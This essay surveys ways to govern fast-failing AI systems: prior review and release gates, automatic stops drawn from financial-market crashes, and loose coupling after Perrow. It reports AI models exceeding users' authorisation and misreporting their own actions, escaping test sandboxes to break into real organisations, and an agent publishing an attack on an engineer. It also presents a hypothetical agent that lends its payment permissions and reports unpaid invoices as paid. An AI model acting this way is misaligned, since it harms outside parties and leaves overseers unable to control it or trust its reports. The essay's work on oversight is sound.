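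Amodei has since moved towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI may work on its own successors, so that recursive self-improvement never becomes complete, and would pace frontier development more generally. Outside evaluators had already started work at Anthropic when the paper was published. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

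### A named person, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues, researchers in Sweden and London, focus on who can say no rather than on how fast is too fast. In their view, people control a system only if somebody can spot serious trouble, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what it has done. That person must also have something to lose by not acting. The researchers propose three measures.

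First, every consequential decision has a named owner. Before acting, the laboratory records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. The laboratory later adds what happened. The public sees a summary with the owner's name, while the evidence and the challengers' names stay with a supervisor so that junior staff can object safely. If something goes badly wrong, a public review examines whether the owner dealt properly with the evidence and the warnings. It does not punish a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

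That supervisor, the second measure, is an independent team inside the laboratory. It has the authority to stop any training run above a set amount of computing power, the release of any model above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test them. An unresolved concern goes to a senior person at the laboratory, then to the board, and then to an outside body, with a time limit at each stage.

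Embedded evaluators, by contrast, can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. They also lack independence if the company they examine pays them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor millions. The auditor approved Enron's accounts, and both firms later collapsed. The researchers propose that all participating laboratories pay into a common fund managed by an independent body. This should weaken the financial pressure, but evaluators would still need the laboratory's help to understand what they see, and many qualified people have worked for a laboratory or hope to. Even the power to stop a release is not enough if nobody uses it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

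The third measure is a pair of published times. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents it set in advance. No value of either time can be considered safe, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. If the gap between them widens, checking may be falling behind.

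The completion rule turns the warning into a decision. It is a list, published in advance, of what reviewers must finish before the laboratory takes its next major step. The list may include particular tests, the review of past incidents, and open questions that somebody must either resolve or explicitly accept. The rule is meant to keep unresolved questions from piling up as review debt.

Rosenbacke and colleagues do not expect anyone to adopt all this at once.

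| Stage | What it adds | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Decision records, a list of who holds which power, both clocks and the completion rule | One laboratory |
| Contract | An outside supervisor's power to stop, and a binding penalty for breaking the rule | Enough laboratories to limit the disadvantage of going first |
| Law | Licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions | Governments |

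For now they ask only for publication, and they state that they are not asking anyone to slow down. They disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review. They offer their fifty historical parallels, from football referees to bank supervisors, as illustrations, not as evidence that the scheme would work for AI.

### One release, from training to customers

Suppose a laboratory is building an agent to handle companies' invoices. A contract already gives its supervisor the power to stop a release. Before training begins, the laboratory makes Anna Berg responsible for the release decision and publishes the conditions for completing the review. The review team must test groups of agents working together, examine every serious incident from the previous model, and list all open questions. Berg must resolve each question or accept it in writing.

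Training starts on day 0 and the model is ready on day 120, which stops the first clock. The review team then starts its review. On day 200, a tester finds that an agent will sometimes lend its payment permissions to another agent that has none, which no test of a single agent would have revealed. The tester objects in writing.

Berg has a large customer waiting and wants to release the model on day 210 and fix it later. The supervisor refuses because the question is still open. Engineers change the software so that no agent can transfer its permissions, and the team repeats the test. The review ends on day 300, so the time to check is 180 days. The public summary states that Berg owned the decision and changed it after a challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed this way more informative than the number of stops, since a laboratory that often has to stop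 releases may be building carelessly.

The one remaining question is why the agent reported an unpaid invoice as paid in 4 of 1,000 trials. Berg accepts leaving this unanswered in writing and limits the first version to preparing payments for a person to approve. The rule now allows the release, but the question carries over to the next model as review debt. A completion rule cannot prevent such debt if the owner is willing to accept every open question, but it does ensure that the debt is recorded under somebody's name.

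Each invoice agent then goes on a register with a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. This prevents agents from running after everyone has forgotten them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, as rough evidence, a survey conducted for a vendor of control tools in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved.

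Without the contract, Berg could have released the model on day 210. The laboratory would have had to admit publicly that it had broken its own rule, but no outsider could have stopped the release.

### How review debt builds up

Now suppose the same laboratory starts training each new model as soon as the last one is ready. Each model takes four months to build and six to check, and one team does all the checking.

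| Model | Ready | Review ends | Wait for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 months |
| 2 | Month 8 | Month 16 | 8 months |
| 3 | Month 12 | Month 22 | 10 months |
| 4 | Month 16 | Month 28 | 12 months |

Each model waits two months longer for review than the one before it, because reviewing a model takes two months longer than building one. When the team finishes reviewing the first model, the second has been ready for two months and the third is half built. Commercial pressure to skip or shorten reviews will presumably grow with the wait.

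Hiring a second team would keep the wait at six months, because two reviews could run at once. But the second model would still be complete two months before the full findings on the first were ready, so those findings could not shape its training. To learn from each review in time, the laboratory must either check faster or delay the next training run. Checking during training would help, and the evaluators in Amodei's plan could do some of that because they would see the training process as well as the finished model.

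### Boards, gates and stages

Managers who want to check a system before release have three familiar tools. The first is a review board, which brings together people from fields such as engineering, security and law to examine a proposed release. Its value depends heavily on whether it has a veto, because a product team under pressure can ignore a board that only advises. The second is a go/no-go poll like the one before a rocket launch, when mission control asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The third is letting any worker halt the work. Toyota let anyone on the production line pull a cord to stop the factory, and managers could not punish the worker for it.

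A release gate is a point that a system may not pass until it meets written conditions. The conditions must be definite, such as no unauthorised payments in 10,000 trials, or people will argue about them when the deadline arrives. A system that passes can still fail in use. By a standard statistical rule, zero failures in *n* independent trials gives about 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, which is 3 in 10,000 for 10,000 trials. If customers then run a million tasks a day, up to 300 could fail each day, even if the trials matched real use perfectly.

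Staged access limits the harm from faults that pre-release checks may miss. The company releases the system first to its own staff, then to a few customers, and only later to everyone. Anthropic stopped at an early stage with Claude Mythos Preview and withheld the model from general release.

However, a small trial can be falsely reassuring about cascades. In the earlier example, each recipient has a 10 per cent chance of accepting an error. Errors die out if every agent sends work to five others during the trial, but they can spread without limit if every agent sends work to eleven after full release. This is the most serious objection to prior review, because reviewers may do everything right and still approve a system that will fail.

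Supporters can answer that a company should treat every large increase in connections as a new release that must pass its own check. In the example, the company would go from five recipients to seven and then to nine, measuring at each step how often errors spread. This would probably catch many problems, but it takes time, and it works only for connections that the company controls, not when a customer links the agent to another firm's agents.

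### What governments ask for

The European Union's AI Act makes some checks before release compulsory, although its main duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. The United States has relied on voluntary agreements. An executive order of June 2026 invited companies to submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). According to PPC Land, an earlier draft had proposed a review period of 90 days. President Trump called off the signing of that draft in May, telling reporters that nothing should "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026).

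Thirty days is enough to run a prepared set of tests, but the hypothetical invoice agent's most dangerous fault came to light only after 80 days.

A broader agreement followed on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

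1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

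Like the scheme of Rosenbacke and colleagues, the accord provides outside scrutiny and a clear route to the board, but unlike that scheme, it does not let an outsider stop a release. The auditor reports, and the company's own board decides what to do. The accord creates no legal duties at present, though *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes it as allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

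Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm. The accord is weak when safety and profit conflict, because a company that ignored its auditor would risk its reputation and possibly a new law but would break no existing rule.

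### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had reportedly planned to use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions properly.

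An agent that exceeds its authority can spread a failure to systems that should have been out of reach, and one that misreports its actions makes the failure harder to notice. The OpenAI case is good evidence that a test before release can change a company's decision even when competition is fierce, but it is weaker evidence about cascades. OpenAI could compare the new model with an old one on the same tests, which is much easier than predicting how thousands of agents will affect one another. The company with the power to stop the release also stood to profit from it. Nobody can tell how much harm the decision prevented, because when a review succeeds, there is no accident to measure.

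The cost of delaying a model's release is easier to see than the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that a three-month delay costs a company $60 million and a serious failure would cost it $2 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that failure by more than 3 percentage points, since $60 million is 3 per cent of $2 billion. A real company would struggle to estimate that change in probability. It would also tend to check too little if other people would bear most of the damage.

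Delay also harms customers and patients. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Good AI systems may also be among the best defences against dangerous ones, so a delay can leave people less protected. Amodei replies that progress would still seem fast at a slower pace, and that the extra time is worth having only if developers use it to make their systems safer. This is a reasonable case for a delay of months with a clear purpose, but not for an open-ended one.

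### When the test is the accident

Checking before release assumes that a system can do little harm while people are checking it. Several incidents in 2026, all during testing, cast doubt on that. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and broken into the systems of real organisations. Mascellino reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models had got beyond their test environments.

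Supporters respond by moving the first check earlier. Two of the three stops that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose can apply before release, one to the start of a large training run and the other to letting agents out of a sandbox. The White House accord also covers training. This is a sensible correction, but it changes what reviewers have to judge. Before a dangerous test, they must decide whether the sandbox will contain a model whose abilities they don't yet know.

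The best way to find dangerous interactions between agents is to run many of them together with real tools and real connections, but this kind of test is also the most likely to harm people outside it. A sealed simulation is safer, but it leaves out some of the connections through which a cascade would spread, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Testers can reduce this conflict, but not remove it, by starting in a sealed environment and adding real connections one at a time.

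Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on containment, monitoring and reliable shutdown, which it does not provide. If a system can act faster than a person can respond, they regard the decision to run it as irreversible and would require two people to approve it first.

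## The case for automatic stops in running systems

Supporters of automatic stops argue that because some systems act faster than people can respond, a machine should stop them. People still make the decision, but weeks earlier, when they have time to debate it. They choose what to measure, what limit to set and what should happen when it is exceeded. Software then carries out their choice in a fraction of a second.

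During a failure, nobody knows exactly what is wrong. Stopping a healthy system costs money immediately, and whoever ordered the stop will have to explain it, so waiting five more minutes nearly always looks reasonable, even when the damage doubles in that time. An automatic limit set in advance stops the system without anyone having to decide under that pressure. It can also catch faults that no reviewer thought of. For example, a cap on total spending works whatever caused the overspending.

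Two failures in American share trading, in 2010 and 2012, did much to bring financial regulators round to this view.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, an episode known as the Flash Crash. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) explained it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their account at length and adds an analysis of the trading records.

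The fall began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2.32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund group started selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so heavier trading made it sell faster. Traders who buy and resell within the day absorbed the first sales, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 2.45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

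At 28 seconds past 2.45, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. If such a cascade would move the E-mini price more than six index points either way, a little over half a per cent, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. Trading then restarts with an auction like the one that opens each day.

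Prices stabilised when trading resumed and began to recover soon afterwards. The SEC–CFTC report concluded that a pause gives traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset. This pause lasted five seconds, barely long enough for a person to read a screen, so other programs presumably did much of the reassessing. The fund's own program, however, kept selling into the rising market until 2.51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

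One recovery is not enough to show that the pause caused it. The pause also applied only to futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the securities' 2.40 level.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital had alarms and limits on 1 August 2012, but none that could stop the faulty system. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the disused function on the eighth server, known as Power Peg, divided a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter stopped it once the customer had all the shares. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003, moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005 and never retested Power Peg after the move. When Power Peg ran again without its counter, it kept sending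 orders for customers who already had their shares. It produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or some 19,000 for each order.

The first warnings came before the market opened at 9.30. From about 8.01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and $3.15 billion of unintended sales. If both grew at a steady rate, the account passed its limit within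 the first second.

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight had not given them the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The firm already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded profit-and-loss limits, but it had not fitted one to the system that sent the orders.

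Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The case is strong evidence for connecting limits to controls, but supporters of prior review can also cite it, because the SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the episode.

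### Limiting, pausing and shutting down

People often call any automatic stop a kill switch, which hides differences that matter in practice.

| | What it blocks | What continues | How normal activity resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Actions above a set amount | Everything below that amount | No restart is necessary |
| Pause | All activity of one kind for a time | Preparation, such as entering and cancelling orders | By a rule fixed in advance |
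| Shutdown | The whole system | Nothing | A person decides |

The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange. A broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital threshold, as well as orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or signs of duplication. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The position of the controls matters a great deal. Knight had controls in several earlier parts of its system, but they could not catch errors that arose later, in the software that sent the orders out. A control that compared the orders leaving that software with the orders entering it would have shown thousands going out for every one that came in.

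In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt in any share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney reported in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). This halt came only after a trade had already moved the price. The system that replaced it from 2013, known as limit up–limit down, blocks the trade itself. Exchanges refuse trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either side during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A single mistyped order therefore does little harm, and if pressure on the price persists, the pause gives everyone time to look into it.

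Market-wide halts are much rarer. They depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent stops trading on all American exchanges for at least 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13 per cent, but only between 9.30 a.m. and 3.25 p.m., according to Stake, a broker. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day at any hour. The industry introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent in a day. According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, they were triggered only once before 2020, in October 1997, so the Flash Crash did not trigger them. In 2020, falls of 7 per cent triggered four halts by 23 March, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption* (2020).

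The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. A firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel selectively. The same regulation requires a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. A throttle like this would probably have stopped Power Peg early. The kill function alone would have helped less, because it cancels waiting orders and cannot reverse completed trades.

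None of these rules removes human discretion. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes discretionary powers to stop trading, including an exchange's power to suspend a share and the CFTC's emergency power to direct the markets it oversees. Such powers are useful in events that the rule-makers did not foresee, if the events last long enough for someone to use them.

### The Bank of England and trading agents

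AI agents could make markets faster and harder to predict. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's Sintra forum on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify swings in a market under stress, especially if their objectives have drifted from the ones their owners set. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden suggested this work could also explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide when faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

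Breeden also thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every agent action, meaning that a person must approve each action before it happens. If agents take 10,000 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, the firm needs more than 80 people approving actions without a break, and it loses the speed it bought the agents for.

In the speech, Breeden raised a market-wide stop for agents as a research question but did not propose one. She said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. Existing halts cover agents to some extent, because a 7 per cent fall stops trading whatever caused it. A new stop would have to do more, such as blocking AI-driven orders while other trading continued. Exchanges would then need a reliable way to tell which orders came from agents.

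In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, of taking a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm". Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not believe the financial sector was ready for a major AI-related incident. The committee wanted the two authorities to run AI-specific stress tests and the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under direct oversight by the end of 2026.

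The Bank rejected the charge on 1 April in Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). The letter lists a 2022 discussion paper, 2023 principles for managing the risks of banks' models, regular surveys, and a joint forum with the industry. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and wrote that the Bank was building AI into its scenario work and operational resilience tests. She added that the evidence so far suggested firms had not adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk was likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

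Most of the work on the Bank's list consists of studying, consulting and monitoring, none of which would stop a faulty agent when it malfunctions. The Bank could reasonably argue that nobody can set a sensible threshold for a market of agents before learning how such a market behaves. That is a better reason to run the simulations than to leave the question of stops until they are finished. Firms can put limits on their own agents in the meantime.

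### Agents as a kind of malware

Security specialists have reached similar conclusions from studying hostile software. Sindhav borrows the comparison of AI agents with malware from Andrew Burt, who made it in the *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. According to Digital Today's summary, Burt combines two official definitions to argue that an agent without safeguards can operate like malware. The International Organization for Standardization defines malware as software designed with malicious intent that can cause harm, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines an AI agent as any system that can act on its own and change things outside itself.

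The definitions do not quite support this, because most agents' makers have no malicious intent, but the comparison is useful as advice about defence. A company that finds unknown software copying files across its network will isolate it before asking about its purpose, and a malfunctioning agent calls for the same response. Krebs on Security (2026) made a related point that month, writing that agents blur the line between "trusted co-worker and insider threat". An agent already has a login, so it does not have to break in as ordinary malware does.

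Burt recommends involving legal and security teams early, weighing benefits against risks before deployment, and building in a kill switch that works automatically when an agent behaves abnormally or strays into a high-risk field such as medicine. In one of the article's examples, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, an engineer on a widely used programming library who had disparaged AI-written code. A safeguard should have limited the agent to writing and submitting code, so that it could not post anything elsewhere. The example supports narrow permissions more than the kill switch, because publishing a blog post is ordinary for software and an automatic switch would have had to recognise this one as abnormal.

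In July 2026, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026), which correspond closely to a limit, a pause and a shutdown. The Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). For a fast failure, the duty to build the controls would matter more than the department's power to order their use, because officials would first have to learn of the failure, decide that it met the definition and reach the company. That could easily take longer than the 45 minutes at Knight.

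### What a manager would install

Suppose an online retailer uses 300 agents to approve refunds. Each approves about 20 an hour, so together they approve about 100 a minute. The average refund is $50.

The manager would begin with permissions. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) recommends that no agent's access "exceed its role and purpose". A refund agent can return money to the card used for the purchase and do nothing else. This limit prevents many failures without anyone having to detect them. Like the invoice agents in the earlier example, each refund agent also has an expiry date, perhaps 30 days away.

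The next safeguards are limits on spending and speed. The manager might require a person's approval for refunds above $200 and cap each agent at 40 refunds an hour. The company also needs a limit on the total, which Knight lacked. If all 300 agents went wrong together, they could approve 12,000 refunds an hour, twice the normal number, without any of them exceeding its cap.

The limits have to sit outside the agents, at the last point before an action takes effect. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose a gateway between agents and the company's systems that would allow, alter or block each action, or refer it to a person. They aim for a decision within a tenth of a second in ordinary cases. The design is still theoretical, but the reason for it is sound. They cite a case in which intruders using AI moved from one machine to another in 27 seconds, which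 leaves a person hardly any time to read an alert and act on it.

After a stop, the retailer needs logs that the agents can add to but cannot edit, so that it can find out which refunds were wrong. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe logs in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before, so any later change to an entry creates a mismatch with the fingerprint stored in the next. The logs should also cover what agents send one another, because errors cascade through these exchanges. In a survey that Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite, only 17 per cent of organisations monitored them.

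Rollback means returning a system to an earlier, working state. It is straightforward for a database with good backups but not for money that has left the company. The retailer could hold every approved refund for ten minutes before paying it. At any moment about 1,000 refunds would be waiting, and staff could cancel them all. The exchange's pause worked in roughly the same way for E-mini orders, which traders could enter but not complete. Few customers would notice the ten-minute delay.

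Finally, somebody must have the authority to stop everything without asking first. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a survey in which 42 per cent of organisations gave authority over AI to a single role, usually the chief information officer, and note that this person often cannot halt a deployment. In the earlier example of the overnight failure, the number of faulty agents grew eightfold while the team waited for a manager's decision. The retailer could avoid such a wait with a short written instruction:

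1. The duty engineer on each shift may shut down all refund agents, and a named deputy may do so if the engineer cannot be reached within two minutes.
2. The engineer must shut them down if the total limit has stopped them twice in an hour, and may do so earlier on suspicion alone.
3. Nobody will penalise a stop made in good faith, even if the system turns out to be healthy.
4. Restarting the agents takes two people, one of whom was not involved in the stop.

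The last rule exists because the pressure to restart a profitable system can be as strong as the pressure not to stop it. The engineer should also practise the shutdown on a quiet day, since an untested switch may not work.

### What to measure and where to set the limit

Price is an unusually good thing for an exchange to measure, because every trade has one, the exchange sees all of its own trades, and a sudden collapse is bad news whatever the cause. But the same measure can serve two different purposes. FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, distinguishes controls that catch errors and feedback loops from controls for markets under real stress. A pause of a few seconds may be enough to break a feedback loop, but people need longer to digest a war or a bank failure. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee that advised the SEC and the CFTC after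 the crash thought the five-second pause had worked well that day but could be too short after a big news event.

The retailer has no single figure as informative as a price. Suppose it monitors the number of refunds per minute, which averages 100 but varies by chance. A fault then starts causing wrongful refunds, at a rate that begins at one a minute and doubles every five minutes. If genuine requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate, three possible limits compare as follows.

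| Limit per minute | False stops | Time to stop the fault | Wrongful refunds by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Two or three a day | 25 minutes | About 210 |
| 150 | Fewer than one a year | 28 minutes | About 350 |
| 200 | Practically none | 33 minutes | About 710 |

Raising the limit from 130 to 150 lets through about 140 more wrongful refunds, worth about $7,000, and avoids about 900 false stops a year. If the fault occurs once a year, the lower limit is worthwhile only if a false stop costs less than about $8. The lower limit would probably fail anyway, because staff who see false stops every morning will find a way to switch the automatic stop off. Raising the limit from 150 to 200 is harder to justify, since it doubles the damage and prevents hardly any false stops.

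Real demand is less regular than this. Refunds surge after Christmas, and a fixed limit of 150 would stop the agents just when customers needed them most. The manager could instead adjust the limit by comparing each minute's refunds with those from the same period last year or with the number of recent sales. But if the limit follows the recent average too closely, a slowly growing fault will raise the limit along with the refunds.

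A small, steady fault is also difficult to catch. Ten wrongful refunds a minute would cost $30,000 an hour, yet total refunds per minute could stay under 150 for days. A second limit of 6,400 refunds in any 60 minutes would catch this fault in about 40 minutes. It would almost never stop a healthy system, because chance variations largely cancel out over an hour. The retailer would still need the short limit for faults that grow large within minutes.

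Neither limit would trigger a stop if the agents approved the usual number of refunds for the wrong customers. To catch that, the retailer would have to measure the harm more directly, perhaps by having people check a random sample of refunds or by tracking complaints. Those figures arrive hours or days later, too late for an automatic stop to prevent much of the damage.

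## The case for loosening the connections between systems

An automatic stop can react only to what it measures. Supporters of looser connections want protection that works even when nobody has noticed the fault, just as a ship's bulkheads limit flooding whether or not the crew has found the leak. They argue that the size of a cascade depends on how systems are connected, so the remedy is a better structure rather than faster supervision.

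A structure that slows a failure also gives everyone else more time, as in the overnight example.

### Perrow and Three Mile Island

The best-known version of this argument comes from the study of industrial accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent it. He classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a system with complex interactions, small failures can combine in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot understand in time. In a linear system, the parts follow one another in a visible order, so a failure is easy to trace. A tightly coupled system lacks slack, allows no delays and offers only one way to do the job.

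Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), includes examples of all four combinations.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand the failure but cannot isolate it. A university often faces unexpected problems, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a nuclear plant, an unexpected problem can spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if rare.

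The theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. *Book Review*, written for an Ohio University course, retells Perrow's account of the four failures:

1. Two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, probably because a leak of about a cup of water had caused a false signal.
2. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance staff had left their valves closed two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have revealed this.
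3. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The light registered only the command to close, not the valve's position.

All four failures occurred within 13 seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and a third of the coolant escaped. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply, which made matters worse. More than half the core melted, and all of it might have if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

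Perrow argues that the operators could easily have handled any one of these failures on its own. Three had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. This supports his claim that extra safeguards can cause new kinds of accident. Each added alarm or backup can itself fail, and it gives operators another reading to interpret. The claim has limits, since the containment building at Three Mile Island was also a safeguard, and it held.

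Perrow wanted society to abandon the most dangerous systems of this kind, scale them back sharply, or redesign them with simpler interactions and looser coupling. But the 2001 article concedes that the famous disasters after 1984, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger, resulted from large, avoidable mistakes and were not true system accidents. Knight Capital's missed server looks like another ordinary mistake. These cases weaken the argument that complexity is the main cause of disasters, but not the argument for loose coupling, which also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes.

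### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, asked why some organisations run dangerous, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. They called these organisations "high-reliability organisations" and studied several up close, among them American aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres.

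On an aircraft carrier, crews land jets about a minute apart on a moving deck, and many of the sailors are barely out of their teens. Anyone on deck, of any rank, may stop a landing. In one well-known case, a seaman reported losing a tool on the deck. The crew sent the airborne planes to bases on land until the tool was found, and the seaman received a commendation the next day. In air traffic control, colleagues gather beside a controller whose sector is getting busy and watch for anything the controller might miss.

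These findings bear on a dilemma that Perrow saw no clear way to resolve without massive redesign. Tight coupling calls for central control because there is no time for debate, but complex interactions call for local control because only the people closest to the work can make sense of an odd failure. La Porte and colleagues found that the organisations they studied switched between the two, following rank in quiet periods and expertise when the pace rose. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned this research into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They recommended treating small failures as warnings, distrusting simple explanations and letting whoever knows most about a problem decide.

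The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to support the high-reliability researchers, but Sagan found many near misses in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the alarm that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights.

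Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. Training was often ineffective, and units protected their own interests instead of learning from accidents. The evidence is more mixed than that, because the officer on the runway showed the kind of initiative that high-reliability researchers admire. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, since it predicts that accidents will happen but not when.

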